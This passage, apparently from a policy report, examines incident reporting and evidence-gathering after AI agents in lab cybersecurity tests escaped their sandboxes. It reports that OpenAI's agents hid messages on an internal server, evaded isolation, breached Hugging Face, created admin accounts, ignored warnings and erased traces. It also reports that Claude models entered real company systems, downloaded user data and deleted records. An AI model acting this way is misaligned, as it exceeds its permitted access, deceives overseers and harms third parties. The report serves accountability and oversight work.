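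This chronology is OpenAI's own, although METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, have also investigated the agents' behaviour. It includes admissions that OpenAI had little reason to invent. The company had detected parts of the problem three times before the intrusion, but the people leading its incident response did not yet understand how the agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. An alert would have helped only if the staff on duty had then stopped the test.

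### Three deadlines applied to the breach

The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a laboratory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. If the five days are counted from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July. The compromise of OpenAI's own server on 5 July probably did not count, because nobody outside the company had yet suffered serious harm. If it had counted, and OpenAI had known then that its agents were responsible, the deadline would have been 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

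OpenAI filed a serious incident report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the AI Act required one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Apart from the dispute over unreleased models, it is unclear whether the harm was of a type that counts as serious. The Commission's draft guidance treats damage to property as serious only if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and Hugging Face could still use code that the agents had only copied. That guidance covers only Article 73, but both articles of the Act rely on the same definition. Taking personal data could count as a breach of fundamental rights, so whether the incident was reportable may depend on what the "limited internal data" contained.

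If the breach put personal data at risk, the GDPR would have required an earlier report from the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion by 16 July at the latest, so its 72-hour deadline fell no later than 19 July, the day before the two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI. A data protection authority could therefore have received an accurate, on-time report that did not mention OpenAI.

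SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. Counted from 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August. Most of the law's incident categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that the breach falls into this category, but would have to show that it met both conditions.

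### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside company that built them had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

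In the incident that Anthropic considered most damaging, the model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it entered a security company's systems. In the third, it broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April, so they could not have complained to an authority or reported a data breach before Anthropic contacted them. If the GDPR applied to an affected organisation and the data included personal information, the organisation would have had 72 hours to report the breach, from 27 July to 30 July. If the code of practice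 applied, Anthropic's own five-day deadline would have ended on 29 July.

The quick account was incomplete. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, after staff preparing material for METR in August found test records that the original search had missed. The later assessment also says that the model in the database incident downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were mainly operational failures, and now attributes them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning by the models.

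An authority should therefore treat a prompt disclosure as a first report and ask for updates. The code of practice provides for further reports at least every four weeks until the laboratory has resolved the incident. A company that discloses voluntarily can decide whether to publish a correction and how much evidence to release with it. Anthropic released the record of one incident and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

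### Near misses and the right threshold

The AI Act requires reports only of incidents that have caused harm. The OECD calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard". OpenAI's discoveries of late May, 27 June and 5 July fit that description better. None of them clearly required a report, although a regulator who knew about all three might have asked why the tests were continuing.

Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, makes a similar point about misbehaviour that falls short of the Act's definition, and notes that OpenAI had no reporting standard of its own for it. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, already goes further by covering incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that have, and by letting organisations report near misses voluntarily.

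A reporting threshold can also be too low. The Commission's draft guidance warns that without a filter, authorities would receive a flow of reports that require no action. The guidance counts misclassifications and temporary downtime as incidents or malfunctions. If a recruitment agent wrongly assessed even 1% of 10,000 applications to one employer over a weekend, and its vendor had to report each error separately, the vendor would file 100 reports.

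Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A duty to report every automated flag would have made the four incidents hard to find among millions of harmless records.

A workable rule would require laboratories to report any confirmed case of an agent getting outside the limits of a test, whether or not it harmed anyone. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a case to report in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. Authorities would still receive some trivial cases, such as an agent that opened a public web page once and did nothing else. For most of these, it would be enough to submit a short form giving the date, the model, what the agent reached and whether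 the test was still running.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so they would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots, and the promise of lenient treatment would matter more to them than confidentiality.

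### Whether a duty to report discourages looking

Most of the deadlines begin when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they may never begin for a company that never searches its records. Searching thoroughly creates legal duties for the company and evidence against it. Anthropic's disclosures brought it bad publicity, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they also led to questions from the European Commission.

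The events of July 2026 suggest that this fear is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic searched for incidents even though Article 55 had applied for almost a year, and it published some that the victims it reached had not noticed. But it had unusual reasons to do so, because OpenAI's announcement had drawn attention to the whole industry and Anthropic presents itself as concerned with safety. A small recruitment vendor whose customers have not complained is under much less pressure to look.

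Lawmakers can reduce the advantage companies gain from ignorance by requiring them to look for problems. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. For recruitment agents, the template could require an alert when the rejection rate changes sharply and someone to respond to it, including at weekends. If the vendor had promised such an alert and then switched it off, an authority could pursue the vendor for failing to monitor, without having to prove when it learned of the 1,800 rejections.

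Authorities can also be more lenient with companies that come forward than with those that wait. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine must already consider whether the company itself reported the infringement. Leniency should depend on a prompt and honest report and should not protect a company that had ignored earlier warnings. OpenAI would be a difficult case under that rule because it published its role one day after making the connection, but its staff had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

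## Obtaining evidence from companies

A company that reports an incident decides which records to attach, and an authority needs a legal power to demand the rest. The AI Office has such powers over general-purpose models, and national authorities have different ones over high-risk systems such as the recruitment agent. American regulators rely mainly on consumer law.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act gives the European Commission escalating powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can request information through the AI Office under Article 91, test the model under Article 92, and demand changes or have the model taken off the market under Article 93.

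### Requests for information

An Article 91 request can cover the documentation that every model provider must keep and any other information the AI Office needs to check compliance. It must state its purpose and set a deadline. A false, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the model meets the rules.

If a company doesn't reply to a request from the Commission, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine only after that, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

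The wording of a request affects what a company hands over. If the AI Office asked OpenAI to describe its monitoring, the company could reply with a general account of its current system. OpenAI would find it much harder to answer selectively if the AI Office asked for every alert about agents' internet access between 26 May and 20 July 2026, along with who handled each one and what they decided.

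In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. The same limit should apply to AI. Officials could ask who at OpenAI read the alert of 27 June and why the test continued, but they could not require the company to say that it had broken Article 55.

### The Commission's first requests

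The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the authorities.

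The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

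That figure overstates how many companies had to answer questions about dangerous agents. Euractiv reports that requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies, while requests about security went to some developers of the most advanced models. The security questions covered how a developer prevents people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access it gives outside evaluators and how it monitors use after release.

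OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received a formal request in August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the letters went mainly to companies without such informal contact.

Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin reports from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The news agency dpa-AFX had reported the Commission's demand in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on 9 October, almost ten weeks after the AI Office gained its powers.

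The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. It had not announced any proceedings by 6 December.

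The AI Office can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so opening them would not give it any new way to obtain evidence. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine, and OpenAI and Anthropic could contest whether the Act covers research.

Staffing may limit the inquiry more than the law does. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. A laboratory can answer one broad question with tens of thousands of pages, which gives a small unit another reason to ask narrow ones.

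### Testing the model

The European Commission may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it does this. The regulation has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

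The Commission must first adopt a decision that states what access it wants and by when. It can ask to use the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests. It can also ask for access to the source code, the servers that host the model, or the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Officials may receive all the access that the company's employees have.

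Officials can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. This could be the most useful form of access to an agent. An investigator could pause the agent halfway through a task, remove one item from its memory and see whether it still tried to leave the test environment.

A provider may not impose technical limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for requests. Otherwise, a provider could delay the evaluation by restricting how quickly requests can be made. At one request a minute, a laboratory would need almost a week to run 10,000 test questions.

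Another provision lets the Commission order the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. If the provider could see the test questions, it could train the model to answer them well. But without those logs, the provider might not notice a thief using an evaluator's password to copy the weights. The Commission should therefore keep its own tamper-evident record of each session, which an outsider could check if something went missing.

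The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can select them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or appoint them directly from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's security arrangements. The company can object that an expert lacks the required independence or skill, but it cannot veto the appointment.

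Testing can show what a model is able to do and how often it misbehaves under certain conditions, but it cannot replace the records of what agents did on Hugging Face's servers in July.

### Corrective measures and the company's defence

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Officials may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

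Such a settlement may fix a fault sooner, but it can end the search for evidence. If OpenAI promised better monitoring in return for closing the case, the public might never learn why staff let the test continue in June. The Commission could avoid this by making the company publish a full account of the incident as one of its commitments.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only initial evidence of an infringement, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

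A company has more rights once the Commission proposes a fine. It receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file, but they may not pass on what they read.

This arrangement could be awkward in a case about agents. The Commission's file might include confidential server logs from Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers would be most likely to notice if an investigator had misread an agent's behaviour, but only outside experts could see the full logs. The experts would have one week to ask the Commission for a version the engineers could read.

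Companies that supply documents can mark business secrets and explain why each one needs protection. If they miss the deadline for doing so, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. If it rejects a claim of secrecy, it must tell the company and allow a week for objections before disclosing anything.

The Commission treats a digital document as never received if it contains malware. This rule suits cybersecurity incidents badly, because when an agent has attacked another company's servers, the malicious code it wrote may be the central evidence. A company would have to agree with the Commission on a safe way to deliver that code, or risk missing the deadline even with an honest and complete reply.

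The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A company therefore gains little by answering slowly, although other companies may delete their records in the meantime.

### National powers over high-risk systems

A national market surveillance authority would lead the recruitment case. Under Article 74, it could examine the vendor's documentation and data sets, remotely if necessary. Other provisions of the Act require the vendor to hand over logs it controls after a reasoned request, and require the employer to cooperate.

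General EU product-safety law also lets officials inspect a company without notice, enter its business premises, and buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. An official could pose as an employer, buy the recruitment agent and send it invented applications. This would show how the agent treats other customers, though the vendor might already have corrected the fault.

The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. In the recruitment case, officials might first give the agent the assessment company's old replies and then its new ones. If the agent rejected good candidates only after the new replies, the authority could probably identify the fault without reading the code. If the results varied for no visible reason, the authority would have a strong argument for reading the wrapper's code to see how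 it processes a reply.

The AI Office can ask for a laboratory's code under Article 92 without first exhausting other methods, although the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The stricter national rule protects small vendors whose code may be their main asset. But it also delays officials, and the vendor may update its software while they work through the earlier steps. Officials should therefore ask the vendor on the first day to preserve the version that ran in January.

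National authorities cannot use Article 74 to obtain the laboratory's information about its general-purpose model. If they need that information to finish a case and have failed to get it themselves, they can ask the AI Office for it. Under Article 75, the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Authorities in different EU countries can help each other within the same period, which matters here because the vendor and the employer are in different countries.

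### Small employers, foreign companies and bystanders

A small employer may have no engineer and no logs beyond what the vendor's dashboard shows. A demand for "all records of the AI system" would confuse it. Officials could instead ask the employer for the rejection emails, the settings as they stood on Friday evening and the history of ten named applications, and ask the vendor for the rest.

Investigators should first approach the company that will delete its records soonest. That is probably the laboratory, because the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records does not appear to cover the model's inputs and outputs, and laboratories have commonly deleted those of business customers after 30 days. If an applicant complained in March, the laboratory's record of the weekend could already be gone, and a request through the AI Office would come too late.

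Authorities can demand information from foreign companies more easily than they can search them. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there, and that representative must give authorities the documentation and any logs the provider controls. If the American assessment company counts as a provider, officials could send their demands to its representative, but they could not enter its offices in the United States.

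If the assessment company is exempt because it supplied the same design before December 2027, the market surveillance authority would depend mostly on the vendor's contract with the company. A data protection authority could still question the company if the GDPR applied to its evaluations. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also use its own powers to help a foreign agency investigate deceptive practices. But in 2020 Congress extended this authority only to September 2027, so a European authority could not count on the FTC's help in 2028.

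Organisations that never chose to deal with an agent hold some of the best evidence. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September 2026 that its agents had used DseWiki, a website in Graz, as a message board. Six days later, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes software for the programming language Ruby. The wiki's edit history or RubyGems' server logs could reveal actions missing from OpenAI's records.

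Articles 91 and 92 do not allow the AI Office to demand those records, because neither organisation provided the model. Both could volunteer them. Since 18 August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have allowed prosecutors and other judicial authorities in one member state to order an online service in another to produce data for a criminal investigation within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The AI Office cannot issue such an order.

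### Subpoenas and preservation requests in the United States

The FTC has wider powers over third parties. It can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant information, including a cloud provider or the victim of a breach.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

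Testimony can provide information that logs would not contain. OpenAI's records may show that staff let the test continue after an alert, but an employee under oath can explain what staff believed the agents were doing and whether anyone disagreed.

The FTC cannot fine a company simply for refusing a demand for evidence. It has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the court considers whether the inquiry falls within the agency's authority and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC enforces the law against unfair or deceptive practices, so to investigate an agent's escape, it needs to link the escape to, for example, a company's public promises about safety. It also has no specific power to order access to a model for testing.

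Fifteen states asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama issued a subpoena. A preservation request makes deletion risky, because a court may penalise a company for destroying evidence it knew investigators wanted, but it does not oblige the company to hand anything over. A subpoena requires the company to hand over the evidence, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it.

| Power | What it can compel | Main limit |
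|---|---|---|
| Article 91 request | Documents and factual answers from a model's provider | Does not reach victims or other outside organisations |
| Article 92 evaluation | Access to a model, up to the level employees have | Cannot recover records of past events |
| Article 93 demand | Compliance, lower risk, or a model's withdrawal from the EU market | Corrects a problem but produces little new evidence |
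| National powers, including Article 74 | Documents, data sets, logs and entry to premises | Source code only after other checks; information on the model only through the AI Office |
| FTC demand | Documents, answers and sworn testimony from anyone with relevant information | A court has to enforce it; the subject must fall under consumer law |
| State preservation request | Nothing directly, though later deletion is risky | Investigators still need a subpoena to see the documents |
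| State subpoena | Evidence relevant to a possible breach of state law | A court may have to enforce it, and may narrow it |

Articles 91 to 93 give officials no right to enter a laboratory or question its employees. The AI Office has those powers only over the AI systems it supervises.

### Access by agreement

Two laboratories have given outsiders access without a legal order. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

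OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedding assessors in a laboratory has advantages over making a formal demand. Officials who make a demand have to know roughly what to ask for, whereas an assessor who works in the laboratory for months can notice a worrying practice that nobody has reported. Assessors can also examine unreleased research models while lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers those models.

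But the company selects the assessors and agrees what they may examine. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners are public officials, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot end their access. When a company redacts an assessor's report, the authority sees only what the public sees unless it asks for more, whereas the answer to a formal request includes the company's secrets, which the authority must protect.

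An authority can combine both methods. If METR's report mentioned an alarming internal test, the AI Office could use Article 91 to request the full results from Anthropic. The AI Office could not use that article to demand METR's notes, but the FTC might be able to obtain them.

The Commission will find it harder to hire these organisations as its own experts. Its rules on independence require it to weigh their contracts with laboratories, including those with competitors of the company under investigation. Groups that have recently worked inside a laboratory know the most about testing frontier models, but they are also the most likely to have such contracts. The rules do not exclude them automatically, so the Commission could appoint them for one part of an evaluation and give the final judgement to someone else.

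### A compulsory accident investigator

In transport, governments often separate the search for causes from the decision to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. It can issue subpoenas but cannot fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff to its investigations, but the board writes the conclusions. US law prevents people from using the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages, so participants have less reason to dispute the wording.

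The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for something similar. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, Hugging Face had its server logs, and the cloud company Modal and a company that OpenAI has not named had other evidence. An investigator with legal powers over all four could compare their records without an invitation from any of them. It could also decide for itself which incidents to examine and when to publish.

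US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies. The AI Safety Board would face a similar conflict if the Department of Commerce also promoted American AI companies.

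Companies have serious reasons to worry about an investigator who can collect their records. Records of a cybersecurity test can contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and the private data of people who had no part in the test. An agency that collected such files from every laboratory would attract spies and criminals, and a leak of model weights could not be undone.

Much of the evidence is less dangerous than this suggests. To find out why OpenAI's test continued in June, an investigator would need the alerts, the staff's messages and the list of people who could stop it, but not a copy of the weights. Investigators could read the attack code on an isolated computer at the laboratory and take away only the passages they relied on. A comparable rule in aviation bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public but lets it publish the relevant parts as a transcript.

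Deciding what prosecutors and regulators may use is harder. Engineers will speak more openly if their statements cannot lead to a fine for their employer, but a company should not gain immunity by telling an investigator everything first. EU aviation law protects witness statements unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations. For AI incidents, lawmakers could protect what employees say in interviews but leave logs, alerts and emails available to every authority that could already demand them.

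## Reconstructing what the agents did

An authority that has the companies' logs, transcripts and emails still has to turn them into an account that the companies cannot easily pull apart. Investigators of accidents and computer break-ins follow much the same procedure, and it suits AI agents too:

1. Copy every record before anyone repairs or deletes the system that holds it.
2. Collect each organisation's records separately, including those of victims and outside services.
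3. Convert all times to one clock.
4. Join entries that share an identifier, such as an application number or an account name.
5. Trace each important act back to its cause.
6. Look for other explanations that fit the same records, and test them.
7. State what is missing and which conclusions it affects.

In the recruitment case, reconstructing what the agents did might take a few days if the vendor had kept a good log. The Hugging Face breach was much harder to reconstruct, and three groups have tried, each using different evidence. Hugging Face combined its own server logs with logs that the agents had left on another machine. A team from METR and Redwood Research studied transcripts at OpenAI, and a third group worked only from traces on the public internet.

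### Copying the evidence before repairs

Repairs can destroy evidence. OpenAI says that in the first hours of 20 July 2026 its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines. These were sensible steps, but an investigator who arrived the next day would have had to rely on whatever copies the staff had made.

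OpenAI had kept the storage from the server it took offline on 5 July. It also preserved the files that agents had stored at an outside company, then removed them from public view. The removal was reasonable because the files included Hugging Face credentials, but it left outsiders with less to examine. *public evidence of the openai huggingface ai attack* states that companies had removed all traces of such attacks by the time they announced them.

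That was an exaggeration, at least for this breach. On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructed many of the agents' actions from public information and released the data. It reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove traces of their work. Public traces are useful to an authority because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face selected them.

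The date of a copy also matters. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages. The METR and Redwood team thought such tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. A copy from 13 July would have avoided most of that doubt.

### Hugging Face's timeline

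Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. The agents had worked from a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion. It then matched the commands in those logs with entries on its own servers.

The resulting timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The recruitment agent's weekend would contain almost seven times as many actions, but they would follow the same short routine 10,000 times. Hugging Face had to piece together thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes (Constellation Research, *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

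Hugging Face used its own AI agents for most of the reconstruction. The agents built the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this work took hours, when it would usually take days.

Hugging Face's first attempt to analyse the attack failed because commercial AI models refused to process the material. Their safeguards could not distinguish a victim analysing an attack from somebody planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. An authority should have such a model ready before it has an incident to investigate.

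The timeline includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, which it could not link to OpenAI from its logs alone. The companies made the link by matching three things: the credentials, the name of an OpenAI server and an account at an outside company. Three matches made a coincidence unlikely, whereas a single match could have misled them because the agents also used passwords that anyone could have found on the internet.

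### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

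OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the agents' first unauthorised messages in May and their deeper intrusion into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, the influence of the test.

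The agreement left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and how training had produced the behaviour, so the investigation explains the agents' conduct much better than the company's. An authority considering a fine would need to know about all three omitted subjects.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. They could quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

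They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings. An official with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

Still, OpenAI supplied more than it first planned. The team began with about 80 transcripts, soon received about 200 more, and had about 1,300 by the third visit. OpenAI's staff answered questions, and the company twice invited the team back after the team reported gaps in the data.

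### Turning 1.2 million entries into messages

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they got around this by leaving messages on an internal server that supplied their software packages. The team received about 1.2 million entries whose names began with the two letters that agents used to mark messages.

Most of the entries were pieces of files rather than messages. The agents had split about 6,000 files, often into hundreds or thousands of pieces each, and each piece was a separate entry. After grouping the pieces, the team had the files, about 63,000 ordinary messages and about 82,000 entries it could not classify. Most of the unclassified entries seemed to be further pieces of files, with perhaps a few thousand more messages among them. The team put the total at more than 70,000 messages and files. Counting every raw entry as a message would have overstated the agents'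 communication about seventeenfold.

The investigators had to estimate when each action happened. Each transcript had only an approximate start and end time, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of single actions quickly enough. The investigators looked for points where an agent had happened to learn the time, for example from a website's reply, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps.

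Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 10 and 14:10 at step 30. The method would put step 20 at 14:05. If one of the 20 steps took nine minutes and the rest a few seconds each, the estimate could be several minutes wrong.

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test favoured stretches with many known times, so typical errors were probably larger where fewer times were known. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

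That is accurate enough to establish which morning the attack began, but it might not show which of two agents acted first. In the recruitment case, 12 seconds would cover about eight of the agent's actions, so estimated times could not replace real ones in the vendor's log.

The team estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, close to the 1,196 transcripts found by searching for the board's name. An AI model then checked the transcripts for signs of the attack on Hugging Face, and its results indicated that about 700 agents had taken part. The team also traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, which helped it work out the order of events.

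### How much of the record is missing

An incomplete set of records can look complete to someone who has never seen the rest. OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find out who wrote them. Fifteen of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of the fifteen to an author. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found authors for six. The transcripts clearly covered only a minority of the attack.

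For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that picked out every transcript from the test that mentioned the message board. The team repeated its check with 100 new messages. An AI agent found the exact action that had written 93 of them and the likely author of six more, leaving one with no known author. (The rows in the team's table add up to 101, so one of its categories is probably off by one.)

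Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. They estimated that they could see only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

Even a perfect result from a sample leaves some uncertainty. Suppose an authority picks 100 of the recruitment agent's actions at random and successfully traces all of them. If 3% of all the agent's actions were untraceable, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. The authority can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the actions are untraceable, which could still be 3,600 out of 120,000.

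With larger samples, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. Tracing every action in a sample of 1,000 would reduce the limit to 0.3%, or 360 actions.

The same arithmetic slightly weakens the METR and Redwood estimates. One failure in 100 means that up to 4.7% of messages could have come from agents outside the data, so the sample supports "over 95%" better than "well over" 95%. Seven messages were not traced to an exact action, so the visible share could be as low as 87%. The team also had other evidence, including an estimate that resets of the agents' computers had erased 3% to 4% of their activity.

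Investigators cannot tell from a sample of the board's messages how many messages the agents sent elsewhere. The agents also communicated through other parts of the server and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the server, but this excluded the outside services. Investigators have to look for such channels separately and should name them in any statement of what is missing.

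A random sample is also likely to miss a rare event. If an engineer changed the recruitment agent's settings on Saturday afternoon, a sample of 100 actions would almost certainly not include that change. The authority should sample to test its records as a whole, but read every entry from around when the rejections began to rise.

### AI agents as investigators

People could not have read all the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each of the 1,300 had contained a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 43 years to read them all.

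Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which searched every transcript for behaviour such as deception, rated what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The three investigators checked selected passages but admit that they often had to trust the agents' conclusions.

The analysing agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Other errors were harder to see. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent concluded that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the act.

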